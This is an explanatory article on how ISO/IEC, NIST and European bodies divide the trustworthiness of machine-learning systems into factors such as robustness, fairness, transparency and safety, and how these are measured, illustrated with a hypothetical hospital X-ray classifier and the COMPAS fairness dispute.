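# Trustworthiness factors for machine-learning systems: how standards define and measure them, and where adversarial robustness fits

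## What does it mean to divide trustworthiness into factors?

Trustworthiness is the word that standards bodies use for whatever would justify relying on a technical system. For a machine-learning system, a program that picks up its behaviour from examples instead of following rules someone wrote, that takes in a good deal: how often the program errs, how it copes with conditions its makers did not foresee, whether it serves some groups of people worse than others, how much it gives away about the people whose records trained it. No standards body has one test for all of this. The bodies divide trustworthiness into factors, such as robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy, and they divide some factors again into sub-factors narrow enough to measure. (Their own word for a factor is usually "characteristic".)

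Suppose a hospital is considering buying a classifier that marks each new chest X-ray as urgent or routine, so that a radiologist sees a suspected collapsed lung before a check-up. The hospital wants to know whether it can rely on the classifier. Turning that into a question a tester could answer takes several steps, and the first is to distinguish it from a similar-sounding question.

### Trust and trustworthiness

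Trust is an attitude. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), a report from the two international bodies that jointly write standards for information technology, defines it as the degree of confidence a user or other stakeholder has that a system will behave as intended. Radiologists can mistakenly come to trust the X-ray classifier after one good month, or distrust a trustworthy classifier and leave its urgent flags unread. The *Overview* acknowledges that people without technical training may base their trust on an explanation of what they see the system do rather than on an objective check of its performance. A survey of the radiologists would therefore measure their trust quite well but give the hospital rather little information about the classifier.

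Trustworthiness is a property of the system. ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), an advisory group collected other committees' existing work on the subject in 2019 and based the wording on the common elements, which may explain why the definition is so general.

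In the *Overview*, "stakeholders" covers anyone who can affect a decision, anyone the decision affects, and anyone who believes it affects them. For the X-ray classifier, that includes patients as well as radiologists and managers, and their expectations can conflict. A manager may want a short urgent queue, while a patient wants no collapsed lung left out of it. According to a note in the *Vocabulary*, "verifiable" includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence, so even a classifier that never erred would not meet the definition of trustworthiness if the company selling it let nobody test it.

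One objection to defining trustworthiness as meeting expectations is that a poor classifier would become trustworthy as soon as everyone expected little of it. Laws and professional rules also create expectations, and these don't fall when staff get used to a bad product. But if we rely on them, then what a system must do to be trustworthy has to come from somewhere other than the definition.

### Why divide it

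The *Vocabulary* partly supplies that content. It lists fifteen factors as examples and states that which ones apply, and so need verification, depends on the sector and the product. The hospital therefore has to choose its factors. It could in principle skip them and ask a panel of experts for one overall opinion, which raises the question of what it gains by dividing trustworthiness into factors.

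Dividing trustworthiness into factors mainly lets different specialists work on different parts of it. The person who knows how to attack a classifier is seldom the one who knows how to compare its error rates between men and women, and neither is likely to be a specialist in medical safety. ISO/IEC JTC 1 has one working group for trustworthiness in general, but that group leaves domain-specific work to specialist committees and exchanges representatives with those for information security, artificial intelligence and dependability, among others. Each factor also needs its own kind of test. A robustness test needs altered images, a fairness test needs to include which group each patient belongs to, and a privacy test may need someone to try to recover patients' data from the finished model. In Europe, different laws also apply to different factors. Data-protection law governs the patient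 records used to train the classifier, equality law bears on unequal treatment, and medical-device law deals with safety, so a hospital with one overall opinion of the classifier would still have to answer each regulator separately.

A result for each factor also tells the maker what to mend. "Untrustworthy" doesn't.

### From "robust" to a pass mark

The method for getting from a factor to a number comes from software engineering, specifically the ISO/IEC 25000 series, known as SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). According to ISO/IEC's *Quality measurement framework* (2019), one group of standards in the series contains quality models, which are lists of factors and sub-factors. Another group defines measures, and others cover writing requirements and carrying out evaluations. The method goes from factor to sub-factor, then to a measure and a threshold.

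A measure is a defined procedure that gives a number. In ISO/IEC's *Measurement of product quality* (2026), a draft revision of the series' main catalogue of measures, the tester counts something about the product and puts the counts into a formula. A typical formula is

X = 1 − A/B

where A is the number of test cases that went wrong and B the number of test cases. The draft's own example is an image classifier that gets 10 images out of 100 wrong and so scores 0.9. A threshold is the value that the measure has to reach. *ISO/IEC 25040*, the series' standard on evaluation, has treated thresholds as "decision criteria", which the evaluator defines for each measure when specifying the evaluation.

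Suppose the maker of the X-ray classifier claims that it is robust. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard on statistical testing, describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so the tester has to specify which ones to test. The tester might choose grainy images from an ageing X-ray detector, images of children when the maker designed the classifier for adults, or images that someone has altered to fool it. If the tester chooses the grainy images, the sub-factor is robustness to image noise.

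For the measure, the tester can use the drop in performance, one of several methods in the draft. The classifier gets 60 of 1,000 ordinary X-rays wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 60/1,000, or 0.94. When the tester adds realistic noise to the same images, the classifier gets 90 wrong and its accuracy is 0.91, a drop of 0.03.

That number has to be judged against a threshold. The draft requires the tester to set one before the assessment, based on the task, the particular use, existing knowledge and good practice. Otherwise, a tester who has already seen a drop of 0.03 could choose a limit of 0.04 so that the classifier passes. With the same results, the classifier passes if the hospital and the maker agreed beforehand on a maximum drop of 0.05, but fails if they agreed on 0.02.

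Reducing "robust" to a drop of 0.03 against a limit of 0.05 may leave out a lot. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 images are urgent, and that the 30 extra errors are all urgent images that the classifier now marks as routine. Overall accuracy has fallen by three percentage points, but the share of urgent cases that the classifier catches has fallen by thirty. The tester could have caught this by choosing a different measure, but nothing in the chain requires that choice. A useless classifier that marks every image as routine would score 0.90 on both the ordinary and the noisy images. Its drop would be zero, so by this measure it would be more robust than the real classifier. Measured this way, robustness means keeping a level of performance, even if that level is bad. This is one reason why a pass on a single factor can't stand in for trustworthiness.

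The chain also fits machine learning less well than it fits ordinary software. The *Overview* points out that SQuaRE was designed for programs that store data in a structured form and process it by explicit logic, and that its model of data quality had no place for bias in the data behind an AI system. The product-quality draft measures functional correctness as the proportion of a product's functions that give correct results. That makes sense for an accounting package with 200 functions, but the X-ray classifier has one function, which is right on some images and wrong on others, so a useful measure has to count correct results over many test cases. ISO/IEC published a separate quality model for AI in 2023, as standard 25059, and a second edition, *Quality models for AI systems*, is at the draft stage.

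The hospital would not find the 0.05 in the catalogue of measures. ISO/IEC's draft gives no acceptable ranges, explaining that they depend on the kind of product and its users' needs. It also warns that any reported value depends on how thorough the testing was. The hospital might hope for more guidance from another document, so it helps to know who writes these documents and what obligations, if any, they carry.

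### Who writes the documents, and what force they have

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee for information technology called JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 handles artificial intelligence, and SC 7 handles software engineering, including SQuaRE. The main body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. The European Commission lists CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as Europe's three recognised standards organisations. CEN and CENELEC work on AI through a joint committee, JTC 21. ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications, has a committee on securing AI.

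Among published documents, a technical report has the least legal force. ISO describes technical reports as meant to inform, not to specify requirements. The *Overview* is a technical report, so a maker can neither comply with it nor violate it. The *Vocabulary* is a technical specification, which can contain requirements, but a committee publishes one when the subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard is not close. An international standard has gone through a vote of the national member bodies, but it too is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. Drafts have even less force than technical reports. The front page of the robustness draft has a warning that it may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as an international standard. The catalogue of measures was also still a draft in January 2026.

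NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and belongs to none of these types. It organises the work of finding and managing risks, and each organisation using it decides how much risk to accept.

A harmonised standard is different because it changes a maker's legal position. The European Commission asks one or more of the European standards organisations to write a standard to support a particular law. The Commission reviews the finished standard, as its *General FAQ* explains for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard then gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission's standardisation request states that high-risk systems that conform to such a standard "are to be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements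 it covers in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Article 15 concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A maker may still prove conformity in another way. An authority may still challenge a maker who followed the standard, but the burden is then on the authority, which is a considerable advantage for the maker.

EN 18286 is the first standard to get this far under the AI Act. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The hospital can't get its 0.05 from this standard either. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, meaning how the maker runs its work. If the X-ray classifier counts as high-risk under the Act, its maker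 can use EN 18286 to put its procedures in order, but not to show that the classifier copes with grainy images. A Luxembourg government sheet from Portail Qualité lists 35 other JTC 21 documents under development, including the first part of an "AI trustworthiness framework".

### Overlap and recombination

Dividing trustworthiness into factors creates two difficulties that an undivided judgement would not have had.

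The factors overlap. The *Vocabulary* defines integrity twice, once as the absence of unauthorised changes to data and once as "accuracy and completeness", although accuracy has its own entry. It defines information security as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability, and adds that it can also involve authenticity, accountability and reliability. Nearly all of these are also separate factors on its list. The documents also disagree about which factors are part of others. The *Vocabulary* lists robustness alongside reliability, but in the AI quality model, as ISO/IEC's robustness draft notes, robustness is a sub-factor of reliability.

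This classification problem has practical consequences. Suppose someone alters an X-ray so that the classifier marks a collapsed lung as routine. The robustness tester may think the security team is responsible for testing this, while the security team, which checks passwords and access to the hospital's network, may think it is the job of whoever tested the model. In that case, nobody tests it. Alternatively, both teams might test it, and the hospital would count the same evidence twice.

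The other difficulty is combining the factors into one judgement, since the hospital has to decide whether to buy the classifier as a whole. The *Overview* describes trustworthiness in terms of "emergent properties", meaning properties of the whole system. If that is right, a classifier could pass a separate test for each factor and still not be trustworthy. The documents give little help with this. The *Overview* puts levels of trustworthiness outside its scope. ISO/IEC's *Quality evaluation framework* (2024), the current edition of the SQuaRE standard on evaluation, distinguishes four purposes of evaluation, including conformity to requirements and suitability for a specific use, but offers no guidance on what to do with the results.

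Suppose the X-ray classifier passes the noise test but fails the fairness test because it misses urgent cases more often among women than among men. If the hospital averaged the two results, a good noise score would partly hide the missed cases. If it required a pass on both, the result would depend on two thresholds that the hospital has to find for itself.

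## Which factors do the standards bodies name, and where do their lists differ?

Before the hospital can set a threshold, it has to decide which factors to test, and it could start from several published lists. NIST lists seven factors. ISO/IEC has both a loose survey of factors and a hierarchy of software qualities extended for AI. In Europe, an expert group advising the Commission drew up seven requirements, which a German research institute then reworked into six "dimensions" for assessors. The lists share most of their terms but group them differently and sometimes define them differently. If a maker tells the hospital that its classifier is "transparent", the hospital needs to know which list the maker is using.

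### NIST's seven factors

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven factors: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Four of the seven are pairs, so the list contains eleven properties.

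The framework's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other factors, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. If the X-ray classifier were no more accurate than a coin toss, it would be useless to the hospital even if it kept patients' records private and was equally accurate for men and women. The base also includes accuracy and robustness.

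The diagram shows "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box because it relates to all the other factors. NIST points out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is any better. For instance, the hospital could hardly interpret a noise test if the maker refused to reveal which images it had used for training, since the test images might be among them. The other five factors are in no particular order.

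NIST took its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety from ISO/IEC's *Vocabulary* but grouped the factors differently. It combined accuracy, reliability and robustness into a single factor, while the *Vocabulary* lists them separately.

### ISO/IEC's survey and its quality tree

ISO/IEC's *Overview* gives twelve examples of factors in its definition of trustworthiness: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. The list omits robustness, fairness and explainability, although the report discusses robustness, bias and explainability at some length. Most of the report covers what can go wrong (poisoned training data, bias, unpredictability, hardware faults) in one chapter and what to do about it in another, rather than going factor by factor.

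The scope statement treats transparency, explainability and controllability as ways to establish trust in a system, and availability, resilience, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy as properties to assess and achieve. On this view, explaining why the classifier marked an image as urgent is useful only because it helps a radiologist decide whether to rely on the classifier. The division isn't strict, since transparency is also one of the twelve examples. This overlap does little harm in a survey that sets no levels of trustworthiness, but it would matter if someone added up results and counted transparency twice.

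Standard 25059 has much more structure. ISO/IEC (2023) started from the SQuaRE model, which divides software product quality into eight factors, and added five sub-factors for AI. It placed robustness under reliability, and transparency and user controllability under usability. It placed functional adaptability, the ability to use new data or the results of earlier actions in later predictions, under functional suitability, which covers whether software does what people need. Intervenability is under security, at least in the draft of the next edition.

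User controllability and intervenability both concern whether a person can step in on time, but they differ in who steps in and why. User controllability lets a radiologist move an image that the classifier marked "routine" to the front of the queue. If a faulty update makes the classifier mark every image as routine, intervenability means the hospital's technicians can switch it off before a patient comes to harm.

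ISO/IEC warns that more functional adaptability isn't always better, because a system that learns from its own earlier choices can reinforce its mistakes. If the X-ray classifier learned from how quickly radiologists opened each image, a few understaffed nights could lead it to give collapsed lungs low priority. A hospital therefore can't simply require a minimum level of adaptability, as it could with accuracy.

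The standard's second model, for quality in use, covers the results people get when they use the system. It lists transparency again, as part of satisfaction, and adds a sub-factor called "societal and ethical risk mitigation" under freedom from risk. Fairness, privacy and explainability have no entry of their own in either model and appear only in a note on that sub-factor, alongside labour practices and respect for the rule of law. Someone who uses the models to check whether a set of requirements is complete, which is one of the uses ISO/IEC intends, would find half a page on robustness but only a single word on fairness.

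CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the draft second edition, adds environmental sustainability under performance efficiency. It also adds a model for AI services, which covers matters such as whether a service can be customised. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026. Other changes have little to do with AI and are needed to match ISO/IEC's 2023 revision of its general software quality model. Usability becomes "interaction capability", portability becomes "flexibility", and safety becomes a ninth factor, with sub-factors such as "fail safe" and "hazard warning". The draft keeps robustness under reliability and fairness in the note.

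NIST and 25059 also define robustness differently. 25059 defines it as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness (how far its results are right) under any circumstances. NIST adds that a robust system should minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. Suppose the X-ray classifier is as accurate on children as on adults, but its errors on adults are mostly false alarms while its errors on children are mostly missed collapsed lungs. It would be robust under 25059's definition but probably not under NIST's.

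### Two European lists

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Its seven requirements are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. They reflect the group's focus on what a society should demand of AI. Accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack all fall under "technical robustness and safety", while societal and environmental well-being is a separate requirement. It includes questions that none of NIST's seven factors covers, such as whether the X-ray classifier will leave the hospital with fewer trained radiologists in ten years.

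*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Expert Group's requirements into a narrower catalog for assessing a single product. Most of the team works at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, so the catalog is not a standard, but it shows what a list looks like when its users have to carry out the assessment. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Each dimension has two to five risk areas, nineteen in all, and each risk area groups risks that similar measures can reduce.

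Reliability has the most risk areas, with five. The first covers ordinary inputs, such as a clear chest X-ray of an adult. The second, robustness, covers corrupted or manipulated inputs that the classifier should still get right, including grainy images. The third covers inputs the classifier was never meant to process, such as a knee X-ray sent to the wrong queue, which the system should catch and reject. The fourth is uncertainty estimation, which covers whether the classifier is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence. The fifth, "control of dynamics", covers decline over time, either because the model goes on learning or because its surroundings change, as they might if the hospital replaced its X-ray machines.

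Every dimension except autonomy and control has an area for control of dynamics. This makes sense for transparency too, since an explanation that suited last year's model may not suit this year's. The other transparency areas are explanations for users and affected people, explanations for experts, and auditability, which concerns whether the maker has documented and checked its work. Fairness has one other area, for discrimination that the system learns during development. Autonomy and control covers the division of work between people and the system, and whether users and affected people know enough about it. Safety and security has one area for accidental injury or damage and one for the integrity and availability of the system. Data protection has separate areas for personal data and business secrets.

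Poretschkin and colleagues' adaptation drops societal and environmental well-being and accountability as dimensions, though auditability covers part of accountability. They restrict the catalog to risks that come from machine learning or that machine learning makes much worse, which is also why they leave out code quality and hardware security. This restriction is sensible for an assessor who can cover the other risks with existing procedures, but a classifier could do well on the whole catalog and still run on insecure hardware.

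### The lists side by side

The table shows where each list puts the main properties. The column for 25059 describes the 2023 edition, except where it mentions the draft.

| Property | NIST | ISO/IEC's *Overview* | ISO/IEC 25059 | Expert Group | Poretschkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Inside "valid and reliable" | Discussed with reliability and resilience | Sub-factor of reliability | Merged with safety | Risk area of reliability |
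| Fairness | Own factor | Discussed as bias | Word in a note | Merged with diversity and non-discrimination | Own dimension |
| Explainability | Merged with interpretability | Way to establish trust | Word in a note | Part of transparency | Part of transparency |
| Privacy | Own factor | Example factor | Word in a note; confidentiality is under security | Merged with data governance | Merged with business secrets |
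| Transparency | Merged with accountability | Example factor and way to establish trust | Sub-factor of usability and of satisfaction | Own requirement | Own dimension |
| Safety | Own factor | Example factor | No product factor; the draft adds one | Merged with technical robustness | Merged with security |
| Security | Merged with resilience | Example factor | Own factor | Part of technical robustness and safety | Merged with safety |
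| Accountability | Merged with transparency | Example factor | Sub-factor of security | Own requirement | No dimension; see auditability |
| Human control | No separate factor | Way to establish trust | User controllability and intervenability | Own requirement | Own dimension |

No property has the same place in all five lists. Even security, which sounds like a settled engineering subject, stands alone in 25059, while NIST pairs it with resilience and the Fraunhofer catalog pairs it with safety. (Adversarial examples, accordingly, count as a security concern for NIST but come under reliability in the Fraunhofer catalog.)

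Merging one factor with another can change what it covers. NIST uses "privacy" to refer to norms and practices that protect human autonomy, identity and dignity. Poretschkin and colleagues put personal data in the same dimension as business secrets, so a leak of the maker's commercial data would count against the classifier in that dimension, as would a leak of patients' records.

Definitions of accountability differ even more. In the *Overview*, it means that an action can be traced to the entity that performed it. A good log can make this possible, so accountability in this sense fits reasonably well under security in 25059. NIST is concerned with the people and organisations responsible for a system's outcomes. A log could show that the classifier marked an image as routine even if nobody had agreed who is responsible for the mistake.

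### Transparency against explainability

NIST distinguishes transparency, which can show what happened in the system, from explainability, which can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability, which can show why it made the decision and what that means to the user. When the classifier marks an X-ray as urgent, transparency might come from a log showing which version of the software processed the image and when. A map of the parts of the image that most affected the result would help with explainability. Telling the radiologist that the result reflects a dark band at the edge of the left lung, a possible sign of collapse, would provide interpretability.

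The Expert Group and the Fraunhofer catalog both include explainability in transparency, which can change a classifier's result. Suppose the maker publishes the classifier's error rates, a description of its training data and its main design choices, but cannot explain any individual decision. The classifier could do well on transparency under 25059, which defines it by whether appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders. It would have a problem with transparency under the Fraunhofer catalog, which also covers whether users and affected people can get a sufficient explanation of the system's decisions. If the maker instead supplied a map with every image but did not describe the training data, the results would be reversed.

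Separate factors seem better for a buyer, because missing documentation and unexplained results need different remedies. The maker can publish the missing documentation, giving up some secrecy, but explaining individual results may require a different kind of model. The broader category still has some merit, because a patient who asks why she waited four hours with a collapsed lung wants an answer and probably doesn't mind which factor it comes under.

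Even when standards bodies treat explainability and interpretability as separate factors, they disagree about which word means what. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix* includes a definition from ISO/IEC 22989, the subcommittee's terminology standard, in which explainability is intended to answer the question "Why?" In NIST's usage, interpretability answers that question. TR 29119-11, an ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems, comes close to swapping NIST's two terms. It defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works, which is more or less what NIST means by explainability. A hospital that asked for "interpretability" without defining it could receive a general explanation of neural networks when it wanted the reason for one result.

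SC 42 has since covered transparency and explainability in separate documents. Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of transparency, and TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability, both from 2025. This division is closer to NIST's than to the Expert Group's.

### Safety as a factor and safety as the goal

Safety raises a different problem, because it can be either one property among several or the reason for testing the others. ISO/IEC's *Overview* defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The X-ray classifier might expose a patient to such a risk if it is inaccurate, fails on grainy images, misses urgent cases more often in women, or is tampered with by an intruder. Each of these failures already belongs to another factor. If safety means freedom from all intolerable risk, it largely depends on the results of the other tests, and listing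 it beside the other factors counts the same failures twice.

Safety also depends on things outside the classifier, which no test of the product alone would capture. A fairly inaccurate classifier might be safe in a hospital where a radiologist reads every image within twenty minutes, since the order of the queue would hardly matter, while a much better one could be dangerous in a hospital where routine images wait until Monday. NIST lists safety as one of seven factors, but says that it improves partly through clear information for the organisations that deploy a system and responsible decisions by those organisations and their users.

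The draft of 25059 treats safety as a property of the product. Its new safety sub-factors are operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. The hospital could test these fairly directly. It might send the classifier a damaged file and see whether the system raises an alarm and passes the image to a person, or marks it as routine. But a classifier could have excellent alarms and still miss one collapsed lung in three, so a pass on this factor would not show that it was safe in the ordinary sense.

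Poretschkin and colleagues may draw the clearest distinction between reliability and safety. Their functional-safety area covers bodily injury or damage to property when the system malfunctions or fails because of flaws in the design of the "embedding", meaning the software and equipment around the model. Missing a collapsed lung because of a grainy image would therefore be a failure of reliability, whereas a classifier crash that went unnoticed for six hours because the surrounding software had no alarm would be a failure of safety. The division avoids most of the double counting, but it makes "safety" much narrower than patients would expect.

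A list can reasonably include safety features as a factor, but the hospital has to judge separately whether patients are safe, based on those features, the other factors and its own working arrangements.

### Attempts to reconcile the lists

Committee members have noticed these differences, and a road-mapping group in WG 3, SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, made the characteristics matrix to try to sort out how the documents related to one another. The matrix has 42 terms down the side and 20 published or planned documents across the top. A code in each cell shows whether a document defines the term itself, imports a definition or gives guidance. The matrix is undated, but it must be older than the 2023 edition of 25059, which it lists as a draft.

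Five rows of the table are empty, including those for traceability and human dignity, and fairness has no row, although bias does. The *Overview* defines "value" twice, as a unit of data and as a belief that an organisation holds. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 also has three incompatible definitions of bias. In the *Overview* it means favouritism, which the hospital would object to. In ISO/IEC 22989 it is a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups. The hospital could want some bias of this kind, such as moving newborns to the front of the X-ray queue for good medical reasons. In the testing report it is a measure of the distance between the model's prediction and a desired fair prediction.

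The matrix records these conflicts without resolving them, but it also contains signs of progress. It marks many of the *Overview*'s definitions as early working versions that are now deprecated, and some later projects, such as the one on controllability, import their definitions from ISO/IEC 22989. Definitions still differ between some standards. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness in terms of a system's level of performance, but ISO/IEC 25059 replaced "performance" with "functional correctness", a term inherited from the software-quality standards.

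WG 13, a working group that reports directly to the joint committee, deals with trustworthiness more broadly. Its remit includes a conceptual model of trustworthiness, shared terminology and a "heat map" of how far other committees deal with the subject. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that the group has 124 registered members from 20 countries. Its main project, ISO/IEC 31303, covers the overview and concepts of trustworthiness and had reached the draft ballot by October 2026. An ontology, a formal account of the terms and the relations between them, is at an earlier stage, although the advisory group that proposed WG 13 had asked for one in 2019. WG 13 cancelled work on a reference architecture to wait for 31303, and in 2026 it set up a subgroup to look for gaps in vocabulary between its own projects.

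31303 might not settle where robustness belongs, even if it is very good. WG 13 leaves AI to SC 42, so it can at most offer a common model and hope that SC 42's members use it.

### The revision of the NIST framework

NIST's list may also change. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) of the framework, a revised version is in progress, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The notice does not mention dropping any of the seven factors. Fairness seems the most likely to be affected, since the framework's description of it begins with concerns for equality and equity. NIST could keep the factor and rewrite the description around error rates. The hospital's comparison of men and women would still fit that description, but the factor would be harder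 to apply to problems that error rates don't show, such as a system that people with disabilities cannot use.

NIST (2026) now uses "SI", for super intelligence, when describing much of its AI work, although the framework is still called the AI RMF.

NIST is adapting the framework to particular sectors through "profiles". Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, proposed one for critical infrastructure, where operators are expected to rely increasingly on AI in information technology, operational technology and industrial control systems. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors covered. The finished profile is to set out specific risk-management practices for their operators, and NIST has invited interested parties to join a community that will help shape it. A profile lets NIST keep one general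 list while changing how organisations in each sector apply it.

### Committee history or different uses?

A sceptical buyer might conclude that the lists mainly reflect which committee wrote them and what it had inherited. Standard 25059 is the best evidence for this. It places its AI sub-factors under categories that software engineers had designed for other purposes. When those engineers revised their general model, safety moved to the top level of the AI model too, although nothing about AI systems had made it more important between the two editions. The differences can't be put down to rival committees either, because WG 3 produced both the *Overview* and 25059, according to the standards catalogue iTeh Standards. The working group listed privacy among the main examples in one document and left it in a note in the other. Politics can also affect a list, as NIST's instructions from the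 White House show.

The lists may differ because they serve different uses. The Expert Group wanted to tell governments and companies what to aim for, and 25059 is for people who write and check software requirements. The Fraunhofer assessors needed to group risks by the measures that reduce them. Under the *Vocabulary*, the choice of factors depends on the sector and the product, and NIST likewise accepts that the full set rarely applies in every setting. For example, a hospital needs privacy on its list, but a factory that checks car parts for scratches may not.

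Intended use explains much of which factors a list includes, but much less about where the list places them or what its terms mean. Those disagreements remain even when the use is fixed. For one hospital using one classifier for one purpose, explainability is still part of transparency in the Fraunhofer catalog and separate from it in NIST's framework, and "interpretability" still has two nearly opposite meanings. None of the hospital's needs seems to account for these differences. History seems a better explanation than use for placement and naming, though not for selection.

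The hospital can therefore adopt any of these lists, provided it checks the others for omissions. If it starts from 25059, it will need to add fairness and privacy as separate factors. If it starts from NIST's framework, it should add human control. Definitions need more care than the choice of list. A contract that requires the classifier to be "robust, transparent and safe" lets the maker choose the most convenient meaning of each word, so the hospital should write the definitions into the contract and name the person responsible for each test.

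## How are fairness, privacy and explainability measured?

Even after the hospital writes its definitions into the contract, it needs a test for each one. Fairness has many exact measures, but they conflict with one another. Privacy has a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only part of what people mean by privacy. Explainability has no generally accepted measure.

### Measures of fairness

The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) deliberately leaves fairness undefined because the concept depends heavily on social and ethical context. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) likewise finds no universal definition in standards or research. The ISO/IEC report warns that bias, meaning a systematic difference in treatment, can occur without unfairness, and unfairness without bias. For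 example, a university that mostly hires people with relevant qualifications is biased but can be fair. Rejecting every applicant involves no bias, though qualified applicants would probably consider it unfair.

The report also lists several kinds of unfairness, including stereotyping. Two apply to the X-ray classifier. One is unfair quality of service, where a system works less well for some people than for others. The other is unfair allocation, since a place at the front of the queue is a scarce resource.

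Most fairness measures for a classifier start from four counts for each group: urgent images the classifier flags, urgent images it misses, routine images it flags by mistake, and routine images it leaves unflagged. ISO/IEC (2021) gives formulas for demographic parity, equality of opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) also defines predictive parity and calibration, neither of which has its own entry in the ISO/IEC report.

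| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged as urgent | P(flag) |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of urgent cases caught | P(flag given urgent) |
| Predictive equality | Share of routine cases flagged by mistake | P(flag given routine) |
| Equalized odds | Share of urgent cases caught and share of routine cases flagged | P(flag given urgent) and P(flag given routine) |
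| Predictive parity | Share of flags that are correct | P(urgent given flag) |
| Calibration | Share of urgent cases among patients with the same score | P(urgent given score s), for every s |

Demographic parity is a poor fit for the hospital, because a perfect classifier would violate it if 12 per cent of men's X-rays but only 8 per cent of women's were urgent. Chouldechova considers demographic parity better suited to hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. Equality of opportunity is closer to what a patient would want, because it requires that a woman with a collapsed lung be as likely as a man with one to reach the front of the queue.

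Calibration matters if the classifier reports a score and not just a flag. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70 per cent chance of an urgent finding for men but 50 per cent for women, a radiologist would have good reason to treat the same score differently for each sex.

None of these measures shows whether the classifier works well. The classifier that marks every image as routine, which did well on the noise test, would also satisfy equalized odds, because it would catch no urgent cases in either sex. A maker could also close a gap between the sexes by letting the classifier miss more urgent cases in men. The hospital therefore needs to limit the missed cases in each group as well as the difference between groups.

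### Why the fairness measures conflict

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, which is predictive parity.

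Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs in dispute, but that its error rates differed between black and white defendants at every cut-off. She also showed that these two findings had to occur together, because 51 per cent of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants.

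Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the prevalence, the share of the hospital's images that are urgent. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of routine images that the classifier flags. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of urgent images that it misses. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct.

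The identity follows from counting images. Out of N images, pN are urgent, and the classifier correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms per correct flag, so a PPV of 0.8 means one false alarm for every four correct flags. Dividing the number of false alarms by the number of routine images, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose two hospitals use the classifier, and at both it catches 80 per cent of urgent cases and 80 per cent of its flags are correct. At an emergency hospital, 500 of every 1,000 images are urgent. The classifier catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 routine images, a false positive rate of 0.20. At a quieter hospital, 200 of every 1,000 images are urgent. The classifier catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 routine images, a rate of 0.05. A routine patient at the emergency hospital is four times as likely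 to get a false alarm, even though the other two measures are the same at both hospitals. The arithmetic would be the same if the two groups were men and women at one hospital.

The maker could adjust the classifier so that it missed 20 per cent of urgent cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of routine ones at both hospitals. But then 94 per cent of flags would be correct at the emergency hospital and only 80 per cent at the quieter one, so predictive parity would fail.

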